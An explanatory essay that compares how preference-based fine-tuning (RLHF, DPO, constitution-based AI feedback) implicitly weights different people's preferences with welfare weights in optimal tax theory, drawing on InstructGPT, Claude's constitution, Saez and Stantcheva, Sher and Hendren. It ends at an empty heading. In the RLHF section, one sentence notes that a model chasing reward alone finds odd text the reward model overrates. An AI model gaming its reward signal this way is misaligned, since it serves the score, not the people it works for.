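# Whose preferences count, and by how much, when models are trained on human feedback

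## What is being weighted when a model is trained on people's preferences?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is fluent but often doesn't do what a person asks, so developers train it again on human judgements. They show people two or more responses to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. This is called preference-based fine-tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the judgements are called raters (many papers say labelers, annotators or evaluators).

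People disagree about which responses are better. One reader wants a blunt medical answer and another wants a gentle one, and a joke that amuses most people insults a few. A single model has to respond to all of them, so its training determines how much each person's preferences count, usually without anyone choosing the weights. Governments face a similar problem with taxes and benefits, since nearly any change helps some households and costs others. Public economics has a theory of how much each household's gain should count, and methods for inferring the weights that would justify an existing tax system. Applying either to a language model requires going through the training procedure to find what can be weighted.

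### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this training that later work treats as standard. The team, at OpenAI, called its models InstructGPT. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training combines conflicting judgements, still starts from the same components.

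Training starts with a set of prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. Most of OpenAI's came from customers testing earlier versions of the model, and hired contractors wrote some more. The contractors then wrote good answers to prompts from a set of about 13,000, and OpenAI produced a starting model by training GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

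To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a utility $r$ and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73%, and a gap of 4 raises it to 98%. Economists call this the binary logit model (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

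The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one score. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the response the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater turned down. If the network already scores the chosen response one point higher, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores it one point lower, the comparison adds 1.31, and training pushes harder to correct the error. Nothing in the formula records who made the choice. Raters are interchangeable here, Halpern and colleagues observe, and a disagreement between them counts as noise around a shared right answer.

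In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model that chases the score alone will find odd text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

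Here $\pi$ is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives every response a probability, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart their probabilities lie, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

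where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential matters for anyone worried about weights. Take two responses that are equally likely at the start and half a point apart in score. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model favours the higher-scoring one by about 1.6 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so by 148 to 1. So a slight tilt towards one group's favourite in the scores can turn into near-total dominance in what the model writes, a danger that Halpern and colleagues also flag.

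Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they published as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The trick is to solve the last formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and hopeless to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it vanishes on subtraction. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its starting version:

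$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this method as much simpler to implement and more stable. It changes little about how preferences are weighted. Rawat notes that the method replaces an explicit score with an implicit one and includes no theory of whose preferences count.

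### Raters, populations, users and everyone else

Phrases like "human preferences" conflate four groups of people. The first is the raters. For InstructGPT, these were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI chose partly for how well they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. The second is the population the raters are meant to represent. Halpern and colleagues model each rater as a random draw from that population, but OpenAI did not select its contractors at random from any population.

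Users are the people who make the requests. OpenAI's customers came from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. Many of these customers were building products for their own end users, whose interests could differ from theirs. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible. A model also affects people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter summarises with it, or the members of a minority that a generated text describes.

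Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this and tested how far their results held for other raters. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. The team also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose data they were trained on. Two raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. These results are decent evidence against overfitting to particular contractors but weak evidence about any wider population, because the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones. They also don't show what people who were affected but never asked would prefer.

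### Equal data weights, unequal welfare weights

A rater's data weight is how much that rater's comparisons count in the training loss. A welfare weight is how much a unit of gain to a person counts in judging an outcome. Economists use welfare weights in their formulas for the best tax rates. Equal data weights do not necessarily produce equal welfare weights, as a small invented example can show.

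Suppose half the people who ask a model for help with a benefits form are new to official language, and the other half are professionals who handle such forms all day. The model can give a plain response that explains every step or a terse, technical one. A newcomer gains 4 units of utility from getting the plain response instead of the terse one, while a professional loses 1, mostly in time spent skimming. Both groups supply the same number of raters, and every rater makes the same number of comparisons.

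Under the Bradley–Terry model newcomers choose the plain response 98% of the time and professionals choose it 27% of the time. Pooled training, which fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons without using who gave them, finds that 62.5% of all choices went to the plain response and learns a score gap of 0.51 in its favour. Someone who counted both groups' gains equally would have set the gap at the average of 4 and −1, which is 1.5. Which welfare weights would produce 0.51? Call the newcomers' weight $w$ and the professionals' weight $1-w$. Then

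$$4w - (1-w) = 0.51 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.30$$

The trained model behaves as if a unit of gain to a professional counted 2.3 times as much as one to a newcomer. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the model gives the plain response 62.5% of the time, instead of the 82% that equal welfare weights would produce.

The logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so once newcomers choose the plain response nearly every time, having more at stake adds almost no votes. Raising their gain from 4 to 40 increases the pooled share only from 62.5% to 63.4%. To reach the gap of 1.5 in the original example, the developer would have to give the newcomers' comparisons about 77% of the total data weight.

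The example assumes a common unit for the two groups' gains, which no set of comparisons contains. A rater who picks one response 98% of the time may have a great deal at stake or may just be very sure which is better. Rawat makes the related point that comparisons determine only differences in reward, and only among the responses that raters compared. The calculation of $w$ borrows a method from economists who study tax systems, in which they solve for the implied weights that would make an observed policy the best choice. Applying it to a reward model extends the method beyond what they built it for.

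### Where the weights enter

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, split preference learning into two problems: generalising people's preferences to new responses, and deciding how to combine preferences that conflict. Researchers, they argue, had worked almost exclusively on generalising. The combining goes on regardless, at several points that look like logistics:

- Recruitment. Anyone the developer does not hire has a data weight of zero. OpenAI kept its team small because that made close communication easier.
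- The number of comparisons per rater. Ten raters who make 500 comparisons each outweigh thirty who make 100 each, by 5,000 to 3,000.
- The choice of prompts. Raters can disagree only about things that someone asked. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. The team also took at most 200 prompts from any one user, which limited the influence of heavy users, none of whom had to rate anything to have it.
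- The loss. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over all the comparisons in a ranking, so a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four. They were trying to prevent overfitting. A developer could equally multiply each rater's terms by a chosen number, and the standard loss amounts to setting every such number to one.
- The rule for combining people or groups. Fitting one score to pooled comparisons is such a rule, and under ideal conditions it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Many developers take a majority vote among raters before training, as Halpern and colleagues report, and then a 3–2 split goes into the data looking just like a 5–0. One could also keep the groups apart and train for whichever is doing worst.

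Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters from a minority group might deserve extra weight on text that disproportionately affects that group. This would have been hard to do with their own data, because most comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor to limit costs, so the data rarely showed whether raters disagreed.

The instructions given to raters also affect how much each person's interests count. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. When a user asks for something that would hurt a third party, the same rater could rank the same two responses in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. This would change how much the third party's interests count, even if everyone's data kept the same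 weight.

### When a model does the rating

Instructions matter even more now that much of the feedback in training comes from AI judges. Rawat describes two ways of producing this feedback. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles, has the model criticise and revise its own responses according to them, and trains on comparisons that an AI generates from those principles. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an off-the-shelf language model picks the better of two responses, and the method's developers reported results on a par with human raters for summaries and dialogue. Either way, the preferences in the data come from the AI that labelled it rather than from a sample of people.

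Anthropic has used techniques of this kind since 2023 and published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, the company says that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, but gives no figure for how much of the training data is made this way.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between those whose instructions Claude should give weight to (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) and those whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. It assigns no numerical weights, but Claude should trust Anthropic most, then businesses, then users, roughly in that order, and businesses cannot override some protections for users. Claude should give a potential harm more weight if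 it is severe, affects many people or involves vulnerable people, and should also take consent into account. The harms it should consider include reputational and legal harm to Anthropic, but beyond that it should not favour the company's interests when deciding how to help.

They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. On this view, Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. This is a weighting problem. Suppose 999 senders would each gain $g$ from an answer and the last would use it to do harm $h$ to someone else. With equal welfare weights, a refusal is right only if $h$ is greater than $999g$. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether the authors expect a harm that large or expect a smaller one and give its victims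 extra weight.

So part of the weighting has moved to the people who write the instructions. Anthropic took feedback on the constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but the text is the company's. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself a product of combining preferences, and somebody still has to use discretion where its principles conflict. Claude exercises much of that discretion when it ranks the responses. A more representative panel of raters would not change the weights in that part of the data. To do that, a developer would have to change the text or how the model interprets it.

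## How does optimal tax theory decide how much each person's gain counts?

Optimal tax theory is the branch of public economics that studies which taxes and benefits a government should choose, given that people will react to them. Economists in this field write down a rule for comparing one person's gain with another's loss before they calculate any tax rate.

### From a social welfare function to a weight on each dollar

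A social welfare function takes everyone's utility and returns one number for how good the outcome is. A common form is

$$W = \sum_i G\big(u(c_i)\big)$$

where $c_i$ is what person $i$ has to spend, $u$ turns spending into utility, and $G$ is an increasing function that the economist chooses. If $G(u) = u$, the function just adds up utilities, which is utilitarianism. If $G$ flattens out as utility rises, the same gain in utility counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

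Now give person $i$ one more dollar. Utility rises by $u'(c_i)$, the marginal utility of spending, and $W$ rises by $G'(u_i)\,u'(c_i)$. Economists divide this by $\lambda$, the amount by which $W$ would rise if the government itself had one more dollar. The result is the marginal welfare weight:

$$g_i = \frac{G'(u_i)\,u'(c_i)}{\lambda}$$

A weight of 1 means that the government values a dollar held by that person as much as a dollar of public revenue. If the government would divide an additional dollar equally among everyone, $\lambda$ is the population average of the numerator, so the weights average to 1.

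Suppose half the population spends \$20,000 a year and half spends \$100,000, and utility is the logarithm of spending, so that marginal utility is $1/c$. A utilitarian gives the poorer half a weight of 1.67 and the richer half 0.33, a ratio of 5 to 1 that comes entirely from diminishing marginal utility. Someone with extra concern for the worse off might choose $G(u) = -e^{-u}$. This multiplies each weight by a further $1/c$, and the ratio becomes 25 to 1, with weights of 1.92 and 0.08. Only the product of the two terms matters for policy. A person who thinks money loses its value very quickly and a person who thinks the poor deserve priority can end up with identical weights. (Harsanyi's theorem, which comes up later, is an argument for leaving $G$ straight.)

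### The small-reform test

With the weights in hand, an economist can judge a tax system by looking for small improvements. Let $\Delta T_i$ be the additional tax that person $i$ would owe under a reform, at their present income. The economists Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, state the test this way: a small reform that leaves the budget balanced is worth making if

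$$\sum_i g_i\,\Delta T_i < 0$$

For a reform to be an improvement, the weighted tax cuts have to exceed the weighted tax rises. A tax system is optimal if the weighted tax changes sum to zero for every small budget-neutral reform. If the sum were positive for some reform, the government could improve on the system by making the opposite reform.

The formula leaves out the fact that people may work less when their taxes rise, because this barely changes how much they lose. Each person had already chosen how much to earn, so the last dollar earned was barely worth the effort, and giving it up makes them almost no worse off. To a first approximation, a person's loss equals the additional tax. The government does collect less than it would if people kept working as much, and the test accounts for this by requiring the budget to balance.

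### The top tax rate

The best-known use of the test is to find the tax rate on very high incomes. Suppose the government slightly raises the marginal rate on a narrow band of income near the top. Everyone who earns more than the band pays a little more, and we can scale the reform so that this comes to one dollar in total. The people inside the band now keep less of each dollar they earn there, so they report less income, and the treasury loses $a\,e\,t/(1-t)$ of its dollar. The people who paid the dollar bear a loss with a social value of $g$. At the best rate, the revenue that remains is worth exactly as much as that loss:

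$$1 - a\,e\,\frac{t}{1-t} = g \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{1-g}{1-g+a\,e}$$

Here $t$ is the marginal tax rate at the top, and $g$ is the average welfare weight of the people who earn more than the band. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share that people keep, $1-t$, rises by 1%. The parameter $a$ measures how quickly the top of the income distribution thins out. At income $z$ it equals $z\,h(z)/(1-H(z))$, where $h(z)$ is the density of people at that income and $1-H(z)$ is the share of people above it. When $a$ is large, the tax discourages many people for each person it collects from. Saez and Stantcheva set $a$ to 1.5 for top earners. If top incomes follow a Pareto distribution with this value, people above any high threshold earn three times the threshold on average.

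With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the top rate is $1/1.375$, or about 73%, if society puts no value on another dollar for the very rich ($g = 0$). This rate raises the most revenue, so a higher one would leave less money for everybody else. If a dollar to the rich is worth half a dollar of public funds ($g = 0.5$), the top rate falls to $0.5/0.875$, or about 57%.

The optimal tax rate depends as much on the elasticity $e$ as on the ethical weight $g$. Saez and Stantcheva's illustration uses $e = 0.5$, which they describe as a mid-to-upper estimate, and there $g = 0$ also gives 57%. So two people who assume different elasticities can agree on a 57% tax even if one values a rich person's extra dollar at 50 cents and the other at nothing. Inferring weights from actual taxes therefore requires knowing $e$ first.

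### Setting the weights directly

Utilitarian weights have some awkward consequences. Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that if incomes did not respond to taxes and marginal utility fell even slightly with spending, the best policy would be to tax away all income and share it equally. Many people would object to this even if it did no economic damage. Utilitarian weights also favour people who get more pleasure out of spending, and justify taxing tall people more, since height predicts earnings.

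Saez and Stantcheva (2016) respond by dropping the social welfare function. They start instead from $g_i$, which they call a generalized welfare weight. It can depend on anything that society thinks relevant to fairness: what people spend, how much tax they have paid, their family background, or what they would have done without benefits. It can also leave out things that do affect utility, such as expensive tastes. The small-reform test and the tax formulas stay the same, with the new weights in place of the old.

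On a libertarian view, people are entitled to what they earn, so the weight rises with the tax a person has already paid. With fixed incomes, the test requires everyone's weight to be equal, so everyone pays the same amount and the marginal rate is zero. A mixed view makes the weight a decreasing function of $c - \alpha T$, where $c$ is the person's spending, $T$ is their tax, and $\alpha$ is the importance of tax already paid. The weight then falls with spending and rises with tax paid. Even when nobody reacts to taxes, the best marginal rate is now $1/(1+\alpha)$, or 50% if $\alpha = 1$, rather than total confiscation.

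Equality of opportunity, in the version that the economist John Roemer developed, says that society should compensate people for a disadvantaged background but not for differences in effort. In practice, this gives a weight of one to people from disadvantaged families and zero to everyone else. A tax office that sees only incomes can't apply those weights person by person, so what matters is how common disadvantaged backgrounds are at each income. Saez and Stantcheva estimated this from American data on people born in 1980–81, counting a background as disadvantaged if the parents' income was below the median. They compared the resulting tax rates with those of a utilitarian who assumes logarithmic utility, using $e = 0.5$ for both:

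| Income percentile | Share above it with parents below the median | Average weight above it, equal opportunity | Best marginal rate | Average weight above it, utilitarian | Best marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 37.3% | 0.746 | 45% | 0.574 | 58% |
| 90th | 23.6% | 0.472 | 34% | 0.255 | 42% |
| 99th | 17.0% | 0.340 | 46% | 0.077 | 54% |
| 99.9th | 16.5% | 0.330 | 47% | 0.016 | 56% |

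Both approaches put less weight on people with higher incomes, but for unrelated reasons. The utilitarian weight approaches zero because an extra dollar benefits a multimillionaire very little. The equal-opportunity weight levels off at about a third, because people from poorer families are nearly as common in the top 0.1% as in the top 1%. The equal-opportunity approach therefore gives no reason for a separate, higher bracket for the extremely rich.

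For poverty relief, the weight is one below the poverty line and zero above it. Earlier economists had asked governments to minimise the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor households fall short of the line. This objective doesn't count the effort people make to reach the line, so minimising it means subsidising the earnings of the poorest so heavily that they work more than is good for them. A different policy could make them better off while raising more revenue. Putting weights on poor people's gains avoids this problem, because the gains take their effort into account. The best marginal tax rates are then positive below the line, and above it they are the rates that raise the most revenue.

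Weights can also depend on what people would do under a different policy, or on whether a tax discriminates against them. A society might give zero weight to people who would work if benefits were lower, and full weight to those who couldn't work even then. The best benefits are then less generous in general, but higher in a recession, when fewer of the unemployed could find a job. Society can rule out the height tax by putting all the weight on whichever group the tax discriminates against. Taxing tall people more is then acceptable only if tall people end up better off.

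Some evidence suggests that people do think in these terms. In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who most deserved a \$1,000 tax break. When two people had the same income and taxes but one got much more enjoyment from spending, 74% thought the difference irrelevant, and only about 4% favoured the person who enjoyed spending more, as a utilitarian would. Most respondents also thought a family that earned \$50,000 and paid \$15,000 in tax was more deserving than one that earned \$40,000 and paid \$5,000, although both had \$35,000 left. An online convenience sample is a poor guide to the exact size of the weights, but these answers are hard to reconcile with weights that depend only on what people have to spend.

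### Weights that go round in a circle

This flexibility can lead to inconsistent rankings of policies. Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that under many such weights, comparisons of small reforms can be combined into a chain in which each policy is at least as good as the one before it, some are strictly better, and the last policy is the same as the first.

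An early version of the paper, Sher (2021), works through an example with libertarian weights. A country has three regions of equal size, and nobody can move. Earning an income of $z$ takes effort that costs the earner $z^2/2$. Consider two ways of taxing a person:

- A fixed charge of 1/2, with no tax on earnings. The person earns 1, pays 1/2 and spends effort worth 1/2, which leaves a utility of zero.
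- A 100% tax on earnings, with no fixed charge. The person earns nothing, pays nothing and again has a utility of zero.

Policy P uses the fixed charge in the East and the 100% tax in the Interior. Policy Q swaps them. People in the West pay a fixed charge of 1/4 under both.

| Region | Tax paid under P | Tax paid under Q | Utility under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interior | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
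| West | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both policies raise the same revenue, and nobody prefers one to the other. The government could move from P to Q through a series of tiny changes that keep total revenue and everyone's utility constant. Nobody gains or loses at any step, so any system of weights has to rate P and Q as equally good.

Now take a small fixed sum from each person in the East and give it to a person in the West. Call the results P′ and Q′. Under P, people in the East already pay more tax than people in the West. Libertarian weights therefore favour the East, and the transfer makes things worse. Under Q, the East pays nothing, the weights favour the West, and the same transfer makes things better. But P′ and Q′ are also equally good for everyone, by the same reasoning as before. Writing $\succ$ for "better than" and $\sim$ for "as good as", we have

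$$P \succ P' \sim Q' \succ Q \sim P$$

which makes P better than itself. Utilitarian weights don't do this. People in the East have the same utility under P and Q, so their weight is the same as well, and the transfer is bad in both cases.

The general theorem gives the exact condition under which this problem arises. Sher calls weights structurally utilitarian if a person's weight never changes while that person's utility stays the same. Such weights always come from a social welfare function of the form $\sum_i F_i(u_i)$, where each $F_i$ is increasing and can differ from person to person. All other weights produce a cycle among policies that raise equal revenue. The proof assumes that a lump sum of money doesn't change how much people work.

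The condition still allows weights to differ between people for any fixed reason, including family background. Equality of opportunity, as Saez and Stantcheva apply it, therefore satisfies the condition, because it amounts to counting only the utility of people from disadvantaged families. Libertarian weights violate the condition because the tax a person pays can change while their utility doesn't. Poverty-line weights violate it too, since a person can cross the line by working harder without being any better off.

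### What a defender can answer

Saez and Stantcheva say outright that their approach is local, meaning that it evaluates small changes from a given starting point and cannot rank two distant optima. They also show that their optimum satisfies the same first-order conditions as maximizing an ordinary weighted sum of utilities. But one can calculate those weights only after finding the optimum, and they hold only there.

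I think this reply works for some uses, but not for most of the interesting ones.

Sher points out that if the present tax system fails the test, the government has to look for a better one, which means comparing many policies. The cycles can also occur among policies that are arbitrarily close together, so considering only small changes doesn't prevent them. The reply is most convincing for a finance ministry that is considering a single reform and wants to know whether the winners deserve the gains more than the losers do. Even then, anyone with a consistent ranking of tax policies will disagree with the weights in some cases.

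A committed libertarian could instead attack the step that rates P and Q as equal. Taking half of what someone earns may be an injustice even if that person would be just as well off under the alternative. This is a reasonable thing to believe, but a weighted sum of gains and losses cannot express it, because here there are no gains or losses to weigh. Sher sketches an objective that can:

$$W = \alpha \sum_i u_i - (1-\alpha)\sum_i s(T_i)$$

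Here $s(T_i)$ measures how morally bad it is to take $T_i$ from person $i$, and $\alpha$ now sets the balance between welfare and rights. This formula ranks all policies consistently, but it sometimes ranks a policy higher because it violates fewer rights, even though it is worse for everyone. Sher, following earlier work by Amartya Sen and by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, holds that a ranking can't be consistent, give independent value to things like rights, and also treat policies as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them.

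The third option is to keep only the weights that pass Sher's condition. This looks like the most useful option for preference-based fine-tuning, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. A developer can give a group extra weight because of a fixed characteristic and still have a consistent objective. But raising a group's weight whenever training has overruled its raters, regardless of how well off the group is, may lead to a version of the same circle.

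### Dollars, explicit weights and reactions

Tax theory measures the loss from a small tax rise in dollars, as the amount of the tax, and puts everything about how much a dollar matters to someone into $g$. Preference training has no such unit, so the example of the benefits form used invented units of utility. A developer could ask people what they would pay for a plain response, but richer people would offer more for the same benefit. With logarithmic utility, \$5 from someone who spends \$100,000 a year represents the same gain as \$1 from someone who spends \$20,000, so the weights would have to correct for income.

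The weights are also explicit. Someone who objects to a 57% top rate can say whether they dispute $g$, a value judgement, or $e$, a matter of evidence. By contrast, nobody chose the newcomers' weight of 0.30 in the benefits-form example.

Finally, people's reactions limit how far a government can redistribute. If people didn't react at all ($e = 0$), the top-rate formula would give a rate of 100% for any $g$ below 1. The standard reward-model loss has no counterpart to $e$, because it treats the comparisons as fixed data. But raters who know that their answers shape the model can change what they report, and users who dislike the resulting model can stop using it.

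## How are the weights behind an existing policy worked out?

The top-rate formula takes a welfare weight and returns a tax rate. An economist who already knows the tax rate can solve the same formula for the weight:

$$g = 1 - a\,e\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The inverse-optimum method assumes that an existing policy is the best one available, then solves for the weights that would make it so. With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, a top rate of 50% is optimal only if $g = 0.625$. A government that believed those two numbers and chose 50% because it thought that rate was optimal must have valued another dollar for top earners at 62.5 cents of public money.

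If $e$ is 0.5, the same 50% rate implies a weight of 0.25, and if $e$ is two thirds, it implies zero. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez did this calculation in 2011 for the actual US top rate, which they put at 42.5%. Their result, quoted by Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, was a weight of 0.72 if $e = 0.25$. Giving the rich a weight near zero would justify that rate only if the elasticity were about 0.9, far above most estimates.

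Economists inferred weights from Norway's indirect taxes in the 1970s. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro worked out how to do this for a whole income tax schedule in 2012, and later studies build on their method.

### What it costs to give someone a dollar

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, calculated a weight for every level of income in the United States. If the government cuts taxes by $1 for everybody who earns close to $y$, each of these people gains $1 and the treasury loses $1 per person. Tax revenue also changes because people react. Some who earned slightly more than $y$ will earn a bit less to get the tax cut, and they will pay less tax. Some who earned slightly less will earn a bit more to get it, and they will pay more.

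Let $g(y)$ be the total cost to the treasury of each dollar of benefit. If the tax schedule is optimal, the last dollar of public money has to do the same amount of good wherever the government spends it, so the welfare weights must be proportional to these costs. When people react only by adjusting how much they earn,

$$g(y) = 1 - a(y)\,e\,\frac{t(y)}{1-t(y)}$$

which is the top-rate formula again, applied at each income. Here $a(y)$ measures how quickly the population thins out around $y$, and it can be negative. Using all US income tax returns from 2012, Hendren found that it is about −1 at the bottom of the distribution, crosses zero near the 60th percentile (about \$43,000 of taxable income) and reaches about 1.5 at the very top. Below \$43,000, a tax cut loses more revenue from people who earn less to qualify than it gains from people who earn more. Helping them by a dollar therefore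 costs more than a dollar, and above that income it costs less, whatever the exact elasticity.

Hendren estimated the size of the gap using elasticities from earlier research: 0.3 for most people, 0.31 for low earners whose earned income tax credit (a wage subsidy) grows with income, and 0.14 for those whose credit shrinks with income. He added 9% to the cost of helping people who get the credit, because a more generous credit also draws in new workers who then claim it. The resulting weights fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. Allowing for uncertainty about the elasticities, he concludes that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich.

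### Weights as costs of transfer

Hendren interprets the weights as prices, so he doesn't read 1.77 as a measure of how much more Americans care about the poor. By making taxes less progressive, the government can turn \$1 taken from the poorest into about \$1.77 for the richest. If it makes them more progressive, \$1 taken from the richest becomes about 57 cents for the poorest. These are facts about the budget, and they hold whether or not the tax schedule is just.

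The prices are useful for judging other policies. Consider a project that would be worth \$100 to a rich person and would cost a poor person \$60. Unweighted, it comes out \$40 ahead. Weighted, it comes out behind:

$$0.65 \times 100 - 1.15 \times 60 = -4$$

The government could produce the same gain and loss through the tax system instead. Cutting the rich person's taxes by \$100 would cost it \$65, and raising the poor person's taxes by \$60 would bring in \$69. It would have \$4 left to share between them, so both would prefer this to the project. The government can therefore reject the project without deciding how much the poor matter, though the calculation can't show whether it should help the rich person at the poor person's expense at all. Hendren is following Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two economists of the 1930s and 1940s who wanted to compare policies by asking whether the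 winners could compensate the losers. His contribution was to include the actual cost of the compensation.

He also applied the weights to economic growth. Average US household income rose by about \$18,300 between 1979 and 2012, and much of the gain went to the highest-income households. If the government had used the tax system to spread the gain evenly, the rise would have been about \$15,000, so unweighted growth overstates the improvement by 15–20%.

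Hendren warns that these weights depend on the existing tax schedule and on local conditions, and that they hold only for small policy changes. Bourguignon and Spadaro's estimates for France are close to zero for the rich, which would mean that tax cuts for them nearly paid for themselves. The estimates may therefore reflect how high French taxes were more than French attitudes to the rich.

### When an implied weight is negative

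At a top rate of 80%, again with $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the formula gives $g = 1 - 0.375 \times 4 = -0.5$. Read as a value, this means that society would be willing to pay to make rich people worse off. If $g$ is instead read as a cost, a \$1 tax cut for rich people raises revenue by 50 cents, because they report so much more income. The government could make that cut and share the 50 cents among everyone else, which would leave everybody better off, so no set of positive weights could justify a rate of 80%.

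In this model, a negative weight means the government could improve the policy for everyone. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, prove this for a much wider range of tax systems, including ones with several taxes. They also prove a converse, that if all the weights are positive, no small reform can help some people without hurting others. All of Hendren's US weights are positive, so he found no change to the tax schedule alone that would benefit everyone.

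However, the test is only as accurate as its model of how people react. Researchers who apply the method often find that low-income working households have the lowest weights, sometimes zero or negative. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, suspected that the models were too simple. In a standard model, a tax break for the working poor draws people into work and leads only those who earn slightly more to work less, so it costs very little.

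Isaak and Jessen instead simulated how German households choose their working hours, using survey data for 2017. Each adult could choose among four or five levels of weekly hours, and couples decided together. They raised the income of one percentile of households at a time by €100 a year and calculated the total cost to the government. Some people with quite high incomes also cut their hours, especially second earners in couples, which made helping the working poor more expensive. The implied weights for the working poor were only slightly below those for households in the middle.

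The weights in this study are about 2.9 for the poorest percentile, 2.0 at the 10th and just under 1 at the 20th. At middle incomes, couples have higher weights than single people, because second earners work less when a couple's taxes fall. The weights make much more sense as costs than as evidence that Germans care more about couples.

Bergstrom and Dodds found that US weights are similarly fragile. In a smoothed version of the US income tax, their simulated weights are all positive. If the model includes the jumps in tax rates between brackets, or adds property taxes, some weights turn negative and the system fails the test. If workers can choose only from a few possible jobs or hours, or if taxes affect wages, the weights vary much less with income. These stylised simulations don't establish that changing the actual tax code could help some people without hurting anyone, but they do give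 a reason to distrust a negative weight from any single model.

### When no weights fit

The method assumes that some set of weights would make the policy optimal. Bergstrom and Dodds show that such weights exist under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, the effect of a small tax change on revenue has to equal the sum of its effects at each level of income, or of whatever other choice the government taxes. This usually holds even if the tax schedule has kinks or people face limited options.

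This method can fail when the government taxes more things than people differ in. Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, and the government taxes both income and savings. One set of weights makes the income tax optimal, and another makes the savings tax optimal. Each person has only one weight, so both taxes can be optimal together only if the two sets are identical. In general they aren't, and then no weights justify the whole system, even if negative ones are allowed.

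Often, though, many sets of weights fit the same policy. A tax schedule reveals only the average weight of the people who make the same choice. If half the people who earn \$50,000 belong to one group and half to another, an average weight of 1 could mean that both groups have a weight of 1, or that one has 0.5 and the other 1.5. Bergstrom and Dodds use fixed weights on people's utilities, which avoids the cycles that Sher found. They still warn against using the weights to judge large reforms, because two sets that fit the present taxes equally well can lead to different conclusions about a very different tax schedule.

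### What US taxes imply about American values

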